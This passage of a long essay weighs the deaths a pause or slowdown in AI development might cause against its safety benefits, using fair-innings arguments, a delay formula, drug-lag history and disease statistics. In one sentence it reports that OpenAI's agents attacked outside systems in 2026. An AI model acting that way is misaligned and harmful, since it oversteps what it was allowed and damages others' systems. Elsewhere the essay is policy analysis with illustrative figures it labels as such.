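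Harris uses the fair innings argument only when people must choose whom to save. If they can save everyone, he thinks the anti-ageist argument applies. His position therefore doesn't support a delay that lets 85-year-olds die without helping anyone younger. The fair innings argument matters if money for ageing research would otherwise buy vaccines for children, or if hurrying AI would risk young people's lives to save old people.

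The view also needs a threshold, and seventy is hard to justify. Harris imagines a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old who need the same dialysis machine. Under the view, they should have equal chances because both are below seventy, but the 30-year-old can complain that the other patient has already had ten extra years. If that complaint is valid, doctors must always save the younger person, however small the age difference. Harris eventually settles for a vague boundary, where the younger patient should get priority only if reasonable people would agree that the older one is nearing old age and the younger one is not.

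A successful anti-ageing treatment would change how long a life must be to count as a fair innings. Bostrom observes that if people normally lived to 500, the threshold would presumably rise to match. A person who died at 85 just before the treatment arrived would have had a full life by the standards of her own generation, but only about a sixth of what the next would consider full.

### The full cup

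Bostrom distinguishes the fair innings view from a stronger one he calls the "full cup", which holds that dying before about seventy is bad but living much longer adds little. The full cup view is about how good the extra years are for the person who lives them, so it applies even when nobody else needs saving. Bostrom accepts that it would make rejuvenation less valuable and the best date for superintelligence significantly later.

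The "full cup" view, that extra years after a long life are worth very little, would also remove most deaths in rich countries from the count. Harris quotes a doctor, Donald Gould, who counted only the 20,000 people aged between 1 and 70 among the 50,000 who died each year in Denmark. Together they lost 264,000 years before the age of 70, about 13 years each. Gould's method left no money for prolonging the life of a sick man of 82. Harris replied that a treatment giving one more year to every Dane in their seventies might gain more than 264,000 years. Someone who holds the full cup view would give those years little weight, so the disagreement is about what a year of old age is worth.

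Bostrom thinks the full cup view seems plausible because people confuse age with the troubles that usually come with it. Old people today often have several diseases at once, are in pain, have lost friends and independence, and expect things to get worse. More years like that may understandably have limited appeal. He asks why years should stop being valuable at seventy for someone who has youthful health, healthy friends and family, and a great deal to look forward to.

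This seems to explain at least part of the intuition, since people who say that 85 years are enough are usually imagining the 86th year as it is now. Some of the value of life may still come from doing things for the first time or from passing through its stages, but nobody has shown that such value runs out at 70 rather than at 150.

Bostrom adds that many very old people value further life highly even in their present condition. He cites *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues, 1998), a study based on interviews with 414 patients at four American teaching hospitals. The interviewers used the time trade-off method, asking patients how much of a year in their current health they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. A patient who considers a year in their current health equal to six months in excellent health scores 0.5.

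The average score was 0.81, so respondents valued a year in their current health about as much as 9.7 months in excellent health. Only 31% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, but 69% would give up at most one month of the year in exchange for excellent health. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, 41% would give up no time at all. Another 6% would have preferred two weeks or less in excellent health to a year in their current health.

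Tsevat and colleagues also asked the people who would make decisions for the patients if the patients could not, mostly spouses and adult children. On average, they overestimated how much time the patients would trade away, and a fifth of them underestimated the patient's score by the equivalent of three months or more. Patients still alive a year later were willing to trade slightly less time than before. Tsevat suggested to the Los Angeles Times that people adapt to illnesses they once expected to find unbearable.

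The study is good evidence against judging old people's lives from the outside. It is weaker evidence against the full cup view, because each old patient chose between a year in poor health and a shorter time in good health. A patient could think that all years after seventy are worth little and still refuse to exchange twelve months for nine healthy ones. The study gives some evidence that patients wanted to live, since those who would give up less time for better health were also more likely to want resuscitation. But it doesn't compare the value of a year at 85 with that of a year at 25.

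The sample also leaves out many of the people the "good death" intuition is about. Patients had to be well enough to be interviewed and to understand the task, and the researchers excluded people entering hospice care. *Health values of the seriously ill*, a related study, covered 1,438 patients, about half of whom were likely to die within six months. Their average score was 0.73, which was lower than that of the over-80s but still meant that, on average, they valued a year in their current state as much as almost nine months in excellent health.

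People view severe dementia very differently. *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016) cites research in which a large minority of people, and sometimes a majority, rated it worse than death. Most of those asked didn't have dementia, so they may underestimate how well people adapt to illness, as the relatives in Tsevat's study did. But if they are right, keeping someone with advanced dementia alive for two more years might do them no good, while a treatment that restored their mind could give them back a life they would want.

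## What one day of delay would change

Someone who dies of a heart attack tonight would have died whether or not governments had paused AI research this morning, because no laboratory has a cure for ageing ready to hand out. If today's delay leads to more deaths, they will happen around the time when the cure would otherwise have arrived and spread, and many of the people who die then are in good health now.

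Campaigners who quote today's deaths beside today's delay can obscure whom the delay would harm. The six-month moratorium that Josh Cason opposed in 2023 would have harmed terminally ill people only if AI would otherwise have produced a treatment in the months they had left. Laboratories carried on without a moratorium and no such treatment came, so in hindsight those patients had little to lose from one. A six-month delay harms people who die in the six months between when a treatment would have arrived and when it does, and nobody yet knows who they are.

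### Moving the whole rollout

A new treatment doesn't reach everyone on the same morning. Let *A*(*t*) be the share of daily deaths that it prevents on day *t*. The share starts at zero, climbs as factories and clinics expand, and levels off at a final value *a*. If *D* people would die each day without the treatment, it prevents *D* × *A*(*t*) deaths on day *t*. If everything happens *d* days later, it prevents only *D* × *A*(*t* − *d*). Adding up the difference over all days gives

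*Loss* = *D* × *a* × *d*

The answer does not depend on the shape of the rollout. A delay of *d* days shifts the curve of *A*(*t*) to the right by *d* days. The original and shifted curves are then *d* days apart horizontally at every height between zero and *a*, so the area between them is *a* × *d*, however steep they are.

The table shows an example with 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, and a treatment that eventually prevents 60% of them.

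| Year of the rollout | Share prevented, on time | Share prevented, one year late | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 6.2 million |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 12.4 million |
| 3 | 50% | 30% | 12.4 million |
| 4 | 60% | 50% | 6.2 million |
| 5 and later | 60% | 60% | none |

The extra deaths come to 37 million, or 60% of one year's toll. If a treatment reached everyone overnight, a one-year delay would cause the same number of extra deaths. A slower rollout spreads these deaths over more years and changes who dies, but the total stays the same.

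This result assumes that *D* stays constant, though it is rising, and, more importantly, that the final share is the same with or without the delay. If a year's wait permanently raised *a* from 0.60 to 0.61, perhaps because the treatment was better or reached more countries, the gain would offset the loss after 60 years. If the wait became a permanent ban, the loss would grow by another 37 million every year. The loss from a one-off delay is limited, but anything that changes the long-run outcome, including extinction, can matter far more.

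### From a day of pause to a day of delay

The calculation so far starts from a delay to the treatment, but governments and companies can only stop or slow some of the work. Let *c* be the number of days of effective delay that a day of pause causes on average, and *p* the probability that the technology delivers the treatment at all. Then

*Expected deaths per day of pause* = *D* × *a* × *c* × *p*

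This is the earlier formula, *L* = *D* × *e* × *s*, with *c* in place of *e*, *a* in place of *s*, and the chance of failure added. With 170,000 deaths a day, *a* = 0.6, *c* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.5, it gives 15,300. Those last three values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The result is 9% of the daily death toll, but over a year's pause it would still come to 5.6 million deaths.

Because *c* is an average, a value of 0.3 can describe different situations. Every ten-day pause might delay the treatment by three days. Or there might be a 30% chance that a pause is observed everywhere and delays the treatment by its full length, and a 70% chance that it causes no delay. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases, but in the second a pause would probably cause no deaths and might cause a great many.

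**Rivals.** Suppose a competitor would build the same system *r* days after the leader. If only the leader pauses, for *d* days, the first system arrives at most *r* days late, so *c* is at most *r*/*d*. If the competitor is six months behind and the leader alone pauses for two years, *c* is at most 0.25. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) wants an international agreement largely because of this limit. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

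Neither Washington nor Beijing seemed keen on a slowdown in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Beijing dismissed the American calls to slow down as fearmongering from a Cold War playbook. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models the race as a game between two players. In one of its four outcomes, called "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, this ends if the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its supply of chips is cut off.

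The limit of *r*/*d* also assumes that the rival does not slow down when the leader pauses. A company that copies the leader's methods, or trains its models on the leader's outputs, has less to copy during a pause and may slow down too, which would push *c* back up.

If a pause doesn't change when powerful AI arrives, it causes no additional deaths, but it also gives safety researchers no extra time. An opponent therefore can't consistently argue both that China would make a pause pointless and that the pause would cause 170,000 deaths a day. Likewise, a supporter who promises two more years of safety work should expect patients to wait roughly two more years for new treatments, unless there is some way to delay dangerous AI without delaying medicine.

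A pause in AI development might try to exempt medical research. Regulators could stop the training of larger general-purpose models and let researchers keep using existing ones, along with specialised systems that predict how proteins fold or which molecules might work as drugs. Companies also have plenty of unused capability to draw on. Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that most business customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with."

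How far this lowers *c* depends on where the cures would come from. If specialised tools could find them, an exemption might save most of the lives at stake. But the argument about the daily toll usually relies on AI that can do everything a medical researcher does, which is the kind of general-purpose system a pause would hold back. Some biological AI is also dangerous in itself, since a model that can design a treatment may help someone design a virus. Bostrom acknowledges that specialised or less advanced AI might produce a medical breakthrough, but finds this more plausible if general AI is still decades away.

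In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September 2026 call for a slowdown, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, specifies that pacing "does not mean halting model training". *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed in a given place. On that definition, new evaluators and safety standards count as pacing only if they change when such AI is developed. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that no company backing the idea had named a model that it would release later. If none ever does, nobody will have paused, and *c* will hardly matter.

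After a real pause, developers could make up some of the lost time, because chips would have kept improving and researchers would have kept having ideas. Suppose the remaining work would take four years at the normal pace. After a one-year pause, better hardware lets developers do it 20% faster, in three years and four months. The system then arrives four months late instead of twelve, so *c* is about a third. Fewer people die waiting than if the system were a full year late, but developers also go through the most dangerous stage faster than they would have without a pause.

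Clinical trials and manufacturing are often the slowest part of getting a treatment to patients, but if they can start only after the treatment is discovered, delaying the AI that discovers it still delays the treatment. When a drug needs eight years of trials after its discovery, finding it a year later means that patients get it a year later. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, and most of the next eleven months went to testing and production. If the design had taken an extra week, the vaccine would probably have come about a week later.

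A delay in AI matters less if promising drugs already wait years for patients, doctors and laboratory space. An AI that found new drugs a few months later would shorten the queue, but might not change when any particular drug leaves it. AI progress could run into such queues. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. If medical regulators are similarly slow, faster reviews might save more lives than faster AI.

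Bostrom thinks the date when developers first have a system they could launch is harder to influence than how long they then wait to launch it. That date depends on technical difficulty and on investment, which competition drives, while a few executives or officials may decide how long to wait. If they alone have a finished system and it could start medical research at once, each day of waiting delays that research by a full day, and *c* is close to 1. For a pause many years earlier, *c* would probably be much lower, because developers would have time to catch up.

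Slowing down could even bring the treatment forward, which would make *c* negative. Venkatesh Rao (2026) expresses a similar idea in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The most likely reason this might be true is that slowing down could prevent accidents. OpenAI put its largest planned training run of one kind on hold after its agents attacked outside systems in the summer of 2026. A worse accident might lead governments to shut down the whole field for years, so a few months of extra care that prevented it would save time overall. But no one can yet show that extra care would prevent such an accident.

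### When a pause misfires

Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He doesn't sort them by their effect on arrival dates, but for many of them it is fairly clear whether the technology would arrive earlier or later.

| What goes wrong | Likely effect on *c* for medicine |
|---|---|
| Work moves underground, or to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states | Lower |
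| Countries sign an agreement and some of them cheat | Lower |
| Chips and algorithms keep improving, and AI leaps ahead when the pause ends | Lower |
| An exemption for national security shifts work from civilian to military AI | Higher, if military developers do no medical research |
| Badly designed rules slow useful applications and leave the real dangers alone | Higher |
| The pause causes a recession | Higher, as research budgets shrink |
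| A short moratorium hardens into a lasting ban | Higher, with no upper limit |

The first three failures reduce the number of people who die waiting, but they also reduce safety by leaving AI development to more secretive people or making it more abrupt. Military exemptions or badly designed rules could be worse still, because patients might wait as long as they would in a successful pause while the dangerous work continued.

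Some items on the list affect later decisions instead. If governments pause too early, people may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If campaigners demand a pause, don't get one, and no catastrophe follows, people may stop listening to them. An early pause would then have led to deaths while adding little safety, and might have weakened support for a more useful pause later.

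The death toll argument is strongest in the last row. A six-month moratorium with a *c* of 1 causes half a year's worth of preventable deaths. But if it also has a 5% chance of turning into a 50-year ban, the expected delay grows by another two and a half years, five times the length of the moratorium itself. An accelerationist who distrusts governments may reasonably worry more about that 5% than about the six months. A supporter of the pause can try to reduce that risk, for example by writing an end date into the law.

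### What one person or company can change

De Grey claims that he would save 100,000 people by bringing the defeat of ageing forward by one day. The same formula applies to this claim about a single career, and the result depends on how many days the person moves the date compared with what would have happened without them.

Suppose 5,000 researchers need another 20 years to finish a treatment, and one more researcher speeds them up by one part in 5,000. The treatment then arrives about a day and a half sooner. With *a* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.5, each day saves an expected 51,000 lives, so her career saves about 74,000. This estimate is generous. Others have probably taken the most promising projects already, and if she adds only a fifth as much as the average researcher, the number falls to 15,000. If her employer would otherwise have hired someone 90% as good, hiring her instead saves only about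 1,500 more people.

These inputs are invented too, but they show why de Grey's version suits a small, neglected field better than a crowded one. When he needed $3.5 million for a mouse experiment, quite possibly nobody else would have paid for it. A donor who offers the same amount to a leading AI company changes almost nothing, because investors are already giving it far more. An engineer who turns down a job there probably doesn't move the date by much either, since many others want the job.

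A company has more influence, but mostly when it is ahead. According to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, Mark Zuckerberg argued against an industry-wide slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse agent over safety concerns without asking rivals to do the same. A delay like Meta's doesn't change when AI of a given ability becomes available if another company would have been first anyway. But Amodei admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field", because other companies chase the leader. If so, a leader that slows down may slow its rivals too, and it shares some responsibility for their speed if it doesn't slow down.

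The same reasoning applies to campaigners. With the illustrative inputs, a person who raises the chance of a one-year pause by one in a million adds 5.6 expected deaths. Those deaths have to be weighed against whatever effect the pause would have on the risk of a catastrophe.

### A proven drug waiting for approval

The argument against delay is much stronger when the treatment already exists. Sam Kazman, a lawyer who campaigned against slow drug approvals, asked how many people had died yesterday if a drug approved today would start saving lives tomorrow. His question is fair for a finished drug. A trial has shown that the drug works, so *p* is close to 1, and doctors can start using it as soon as the regulator approves it, so *c* is often close to 1 too.

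Researchers have tried to count these deaths since the 1970s. A 1962 law required American companies to prove that new drugs worked. The pharmacologist William Wardell later found that British patients were getting many medicines years before Americans did, and he named the gap the "drug lag". Dale Gieringer estimated in the *Cato Journal* in 1985 that the delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 American deaths per decade, or roughly 6 to 33 a day. He thought the stricter American rules saved 5,000 to 10,000 lives per decade by keeping harmful drugs out.

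From 1992, drug companies paid fees that allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to hire more reviewers, and approvals became faster. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that this saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs the agency approved in this period, and that companies later withdrew as unsafe, led to the loss of no more than 56,000 years. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the agency had been approving drugs too slowly.

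The COVID-19 vaccines show how the formula works when the dates are known. On 20 November 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech applied for American authorisation of a vaccine that had proved 95% effective in a trial with more than 40,000 participants. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December, nine days after Britain did. About 40,000 Americans died of COVID-19 in those three weeks.

Authorisation on the first day would have prevented few of those 40,000 deaths, because protection takes a couple of weeks to build up and the first shipment contained only 2.9 million doses for a country of 330 million people. The delay mostly harmed people who caught the virus in January or February and would otherwise have been vaccinated by then. Even for the rollout as a whole, *c* was probably well below 1. Factories had been making and storing doses before the decision, so an earlier start would have used up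 the stock sooner without speeding up production. People at the front of the queue would have been vaccinated up to three weeks earlier, while those who had their first dose in April would perhaps have gained hardly any time.

Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths worldwide in their first year, an average of 54,000 a day. Delaying the worldwide rollout by a day would probably have led to tens of thousands more deaths. The exact number would have depended on the date, because deaths came in waves and *D* therefore varied widely.

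With AI, the treatment doesn't exist yet, and no one knows how many other steps lie between a pause and its effect on patients. A superintelligence may also be impossible to withdraw, unlike a bad vaccine. The drug lag is good evidence that cautious institutions can let many people die without much public outcry, but it doesn't help much in estimating *a*, *c* and *p* for a pause in AI.

### The call for "an extra year or two"

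The argument can be applied to the specific delay Amodei described. He had become convinced that AI was speeding up its own development, and the attack by OpenAI's agents had alarmed him. He wrote that if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used the time well, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

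At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die in one year and 124 million in two. These are the losses at face value, with *a*, *c* and *p* all equal to 1. The other rows use less extreme values, which are also only for illustration.

| *a* | *c* | *p* | One year (millions) | Two years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 62 | 124 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 31 | 63 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 19 | 37 |
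| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The right value of *c* may be higher here than for an ordinary pause. Amodei's year or two is how much later critical capabilities would arrive, so it already allows for rivals and for catching up before that point. It is uncertain how much a one-year delay in those capabilities would delay medicine. With no medical exemption and no queue for trials, medicine might be delayed by close to a full year, as in the third row. If existing models can do most of the useful medical work, the fourth row may be more accurate.

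Amodei also forecasts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. On that timetable, most of the people who would die because of the slowdown are those who will be ill in the 2030s and just miss a cure, as his father did, rather than those who die in 2026 or 2027. He recalls his father's death in his first paragraph, but where he asks for the extra year or two, he doesn't estimate how many other families it would put in the same position.

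His opponents mostly raised objections that don't depend on how many people would die during a delay. Trump was worried about China. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argued that large companies can absorb the cost of regulation more easily than new ones, and pointed out that Amodei's team at OpenAI had once held back GPT-2, a model that now looks primitive. It mentioned that later systems had expanded what AI could do in medicine, but based its case on competition, freedom and past false alarms. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf was less concerned with the pace than with who would set it, and didn't think the industry should regulate itself.

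This may be because many critics doubted that the companies would slow down much, and a slowdown would cause no deaths if it never happened. The New Indian Express compared Amodei's proposed speed limit with the arms treaties of the Cold War, which limited things that other countries could count or detect from a distance, such as missiles and nuclear tests in the atmosphere. From outside, however, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks just like one where an AI is answering users' questions. If nobody can check whether developers are obeying the limit, some will probably ignore it, and *c* will be low.

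Those who wanted Amodei to go further would have to accept a higher death toll. Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. For a ten-year pause, with *c* set at 0.9 because most rivals would be taking part, the formula gives about 168 million deaths at *a* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.5. Lifland thinks a slowdown that long is needed because nobody is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligence safe.

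By November, Amodei was calling for legislation with "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, but he still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei should say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. Such a pause would remove the first reason, because no authoritarian state could get ahead. But it would also bring *c* close to 1, and the deaths of people waiting for the technology would then be the main harm to weigh against its danger.

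## Whether the technology would prevent most of these deaths

The number of deaths a delay causes depends partly on the share of deaths the technology would prevent, *a*, and the probability of success, *p*. The causes of death put some limits on both. An AI that outperformed every human biologist could presumably do a lot about Alzheimer's disease, but how it could help a child who dies of diarrhoea because her village has no clean water is less obvious.

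### What people die of

The World Health Organization (WHO) updated its mortality estimates in October 2026. WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* attributes 33 million of the 61 million deaths in 2023 to ten causes. The figures for each cause come from three news reports on the update: Népszava's *A szívkoszorúér-betegség maradt a világ legnagyobb gyilkosa, milliók halnak bele*, Prothom Alo's *বিশ্বে মৃত্যুর প্রধান কারণ ১০টি, শীর্ষে হৃদ্রোগ* and Nairametrics' *WHO says these 10 diseases claimed 33 million lives in one year* (2026).

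| Cause | Deaths in 2023 (millions) | Deaths per day |
|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease (blocked heart arteries) | 9.5 | 26,000 |
| Stroke | 6.8 | 18,600 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 3.6 | 9,900 |
| Lower respiratory infections, such as pneumonia | 2.7 | 7,400 |
| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 2.1 | 5,800 |
| Diabetes | 2.0 | 5,500 |
| Lung and airway cancers | 1.8 | 4,900 |
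| Heart disease from high blood pressure | 1.7 | 4,700 |
| Kidney disease | 1.6 | 4,400 |
| Diarrhoeal diseases | 1.5 | 4,100 |
| Everything else | 28 | 77,000 |

The list splits up some large groups of causes. Cancers kill about 10 million people a year, but only one group of them is in the top ten. Diseases of the heart and blood vessels killed 19.2 million people in 2023, according to Scimex's *Heart-related diseases caused 1-in-3 deaths globally in 2023*. Injuries kill about 4.4 million people a year, and some 2.3 million babies die in their first month. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* counts 4.67 million deaths under the age of five and another 872,000 between 5 and 14.

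These are estimates, and some are rough. POZ reports that information on the cause was available for only about a third of deaths in 2023. But the overall pattern is clear enough. Noncommunicable diseases, most of which become much more common with age, caused 74% of deaths in 2023, up from 58% in 2000. This helps the argument against delay, because longevity advocates hope to prevent these diseases by treating ageing itself.

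Doctors can do little to prevent some of these deaths. The best new Alzheimer's drugs slow the decline modestly, and nothing stops it. Most cancers that have spread through the body are still incurable. A better understanding of biology might prevent these deaths, and AI systems working as researchers might provide it.

### Deaths that existing medicine could prevent

Many other people die of conditions doctors already know how to treat. Safe water, soap and a rotavirus vaccine prevent a large share of deaths from diarrhoea, and Prothom Alo reports that these deaths have fallen by almost half in low-income countries since 2000.

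Tuberculosis shows how this happens. WHO estimated that 10.7 million people fell ill with it in 2024 and 1.23 million died, or about 3,400 a day. The standard treatment is a six-month course of pills that costs tens of dollars and succeeds in almost nine out of ten cases. But health services diagnosed and reported only about 8.3 million of the new cases and missed the other 2.4 million. If roughly 4% of the reported patients died, they account for some 330,000 deaths, and the other 900,000 or so were among people whom health services missed. Some of those people had drug-resistant strains or were too ill to save, but the standard pills would probably have cured most of them.

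A better drug alone would do little for people who are never diagnosed. AI might still help by reading chest X-rays where there is no radiologist, or by making poor countries richer. A vaccine that protected people for life would help more, because a health worker can give it without finding out who is ill.

Some deaths from the leading causes in rich countries also occur because existing treatment and prevention don't reach everyone who needs them. According to Népszava, deaths from ischaemic heart disease fell by 18% in high-income countries between 2000 and 2023, and deaths from stroke by 26%, even though their populations were ageing. Blood pressure pills, statins, less smoking and faster emergency care caused much of the decline. In poorer countries, many people are diagnosed late and get drugs late. Medical Dialogues reports an estimate that risks people can change, such as smoking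 and high blood sugar, contribute to nearly half of all death and disability.

Optimists expect new treatments to spread faster than the old ones did. De Grey told *Varsity*, a Cambridge student newspaper, that anti-ageing treatments would become universal almost as soon as they existed. He thinks voters would want them so badly that governments would have to provide them, and that the treatments would quickly pay for themselves because old people could keep working. This is plausible for a country that spends a large part of its budget on pensions and hospitals. But a government that can spend only $50 per person a year on health can't pay for an expensive treatment upfront, however much it would save later.

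HIV drugs are evidence for both sides. Doctors had effective combinations by 1996, but a year's supply cost more than $10,000, and millions of Africans died before generic versions cut the price to around $100. Nairametrics reports that annual HIV deaths have fallen by 62% since 2000. Donors and manufacturers got the drugs to most people who needed them, but it took over a decade. If the same thing happened with an anti-ageing treatment, *a* would eventually be high, but most people who died in the first ten years would be poor.

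### A century of biology in ten years

The most detailed optimistic forecast is Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He describes this AI as a "virtual biologist" that would choose experiments, run them through robots or human assistants, and invent new measurement methods. This is his answer to the common objection from biologists that AI can analyse data but can't produce better data.

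His main claim is that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include CRISPR gene editing and mRNA vaccines. He believes better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for several reasons. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. And most don't depend on each other, so different teams can work on them at the same time.

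If progress were ten times faster, the next 50 to 100 years of it would take 5 to 10 years. Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and cells take time to grow.

He therefore expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infections and to reduce cancer deaths by 95% or more. He thinks doctors will be able to prevent Alzheimer's but may find it very hard to reverse the damage in people who already have it. Heart disease and diabetes seem easier to him than cancer or Alzheimer's. He also suggests that the human lifespan could double to 150. By then, medicine might be extending life expectancy faster than people age, and most people alive today could live as long as they wanted. He says there is no guarantee that this is biologically possible.

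Amodei's cancer forecast goes further than his reasoning supports. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years. He may expect AI to do better than a compressed century, but then the trend isn't evidence for his figure. His case for a 150-year lifespan has a similar gap. Life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century, but he acknowledges that this was mostly because fewer children died, and that gain can't be repeated.

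### Experiments, trials and diminishing returns

Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, four to discover and eight to test in people. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the drug arrives after 8.4 years, and even instant discovery would leave the eight years of testing.

AI could still develop a thousand drugs at once, and all of them would be ready after those 8.4 years. Whether that amounts to a century of progress depends on how often one drug has to build on the test results of an earlier one. This may not happen very often with infections, where a vaccine either protects people or doesn't, but researchers may need many rounds of testing to treat ageing.

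Amodei thinks trials can go much faster. He attributes much of their slowness to testing drugs that barely work, since it takes a huge study to show that a cancer drug adds two months of life. A drug that obviously works can be tested on fewer patients, and regulators approve it more readily. He points to the COVID-19 vaccines, which took about nine months, and thinks a year per drug is realistic.

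COVID-19 vaccines were unusually easy to test because so many people were catching the disease. Researchers who tested a tuberculosis vaccine called M72 followed about 3,300 adults for three years and saw only 39 cases, 13 among the vaccinated and 26 among the others. The vaccine seemed to halve the risk, but there were too few cases to be confident, and a trial with 20,000 people began in 2024. A more intelligent researcher would still have had to wait for cases to occur. Ten times as many volunteers would have produced cases faster, but the trial would have cost more, and health workers would have had to find and follow all of the volunteers.

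This problem is worst for treatments for ageing, because directly testing whether people live longer takes decades. TAME, a proposed American trial of whether the diabetes drug metformin delays age-related disease, would follow 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years. Amodei therefore hopes for a reliable biomarker, a blood measurement that could show after a few months how fast a person was ageing. He specifies that it must stay reliable once people start designing drugs to improve the reading.

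A drug can improve a biomarker and still increase deaths. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predicted death. When researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo in about 1,500 patients, 63 people died on the drugs and 26 on the placebo. AI could find better biomarkers, but researchers would still have to check them against actual deaths.

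Another objection is that adding researchers brings diminishing returns. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved roughly every nine years since 1950. The drugs that were easy to find may already have been found, and each new one has to be better than the cheap ones already available.

But Amodei's forecast already allows for steeply diminishing returns. Millions of AIs working at many times human speed would put in more than a thousand times as much effort as the tens of thousands of top researchers whom Piper counted, yet Amodei expects only ten times the progress. This means that progress would grow roughly with the cube root of effort. Sceptics can argue that the returns are even lower, but they need a reason beyond the fact that returns diminish.

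### Whether ageing will yield to repair

An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. If *m*(*x*) is the mortality hazard at age *x*, the probability per year of dying, then approximately

*m*(*x*) = *A* × 2^(*x*/8)

where *A* is a constant. Halving the hazard at every age gives a 70-year-old the risk that a 62-year-old has now, and so adds only about eight years of life. The same rule limits what cures for particular diseases can add. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues estimated in 1990 that eliminating all cancer would add about three years to American life expectancy, and that eliminating cancer, diabetes and all cardiovascular disease together would add about 15.

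To raise the average age at death from 85, about the level in the longest-lived countries, to 150, medicine would have to halve the death rate at every age eight times over, a cut of more than 99%. Curing particular diseases, however many, is unlikely to achieve that while bodies keep ageing as they do now.

In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), Olshansky and colleagues studied life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. Life expectancy rose by 6.5 years on average, or about 2.2 years per decade, but the rise had slowed. They concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100.

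De Grey told Freethink that papers of this kind describe how long people live "in the absence of new medicine", so they are no evidence of what new medicine could do. Olshansky and colleagues partly agree, since their conclusion holds only if nobody finds a way to slow ageing markedly. Their paper is therefore strong evidence against extrapolating past gains, as Freitas did in 2002, but only weak evidence about whether AI could find a treatment for ageing. Demographers have also set limits too low before. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed in 2002 that life expectancy in whichever country had the highest had risen by about three months a year for 160 years, and that it had repeatedly passed predicted limits, on average five years after they were announced.

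So the disagreement comes down to biology. De Grey thinks it is unnecessary to understand or prevent all the processes that cause ageing, as long as doctors periodically repair the damage. He sorts the damage into seven categories:

- loss of cells
- cancer
- senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and harm their neighbours
- mutations in the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy
- waste inside cells
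- waste outside cells
- loss of elasticity in tissues

He says the list hasn't changed since at least 2003, and compares the body to a vintage car that still runs after a hundred years because its owner kept replacing parts.

The comparison with cars shows that an old machine doesn't have to fail. But a mechanic can switch a car off and replace the engine. Doctors can't do that with a brain, where the connections between the old cells hold the person's memories. Mechanics also have blueprints, which de Grey admits nobody has for the body.

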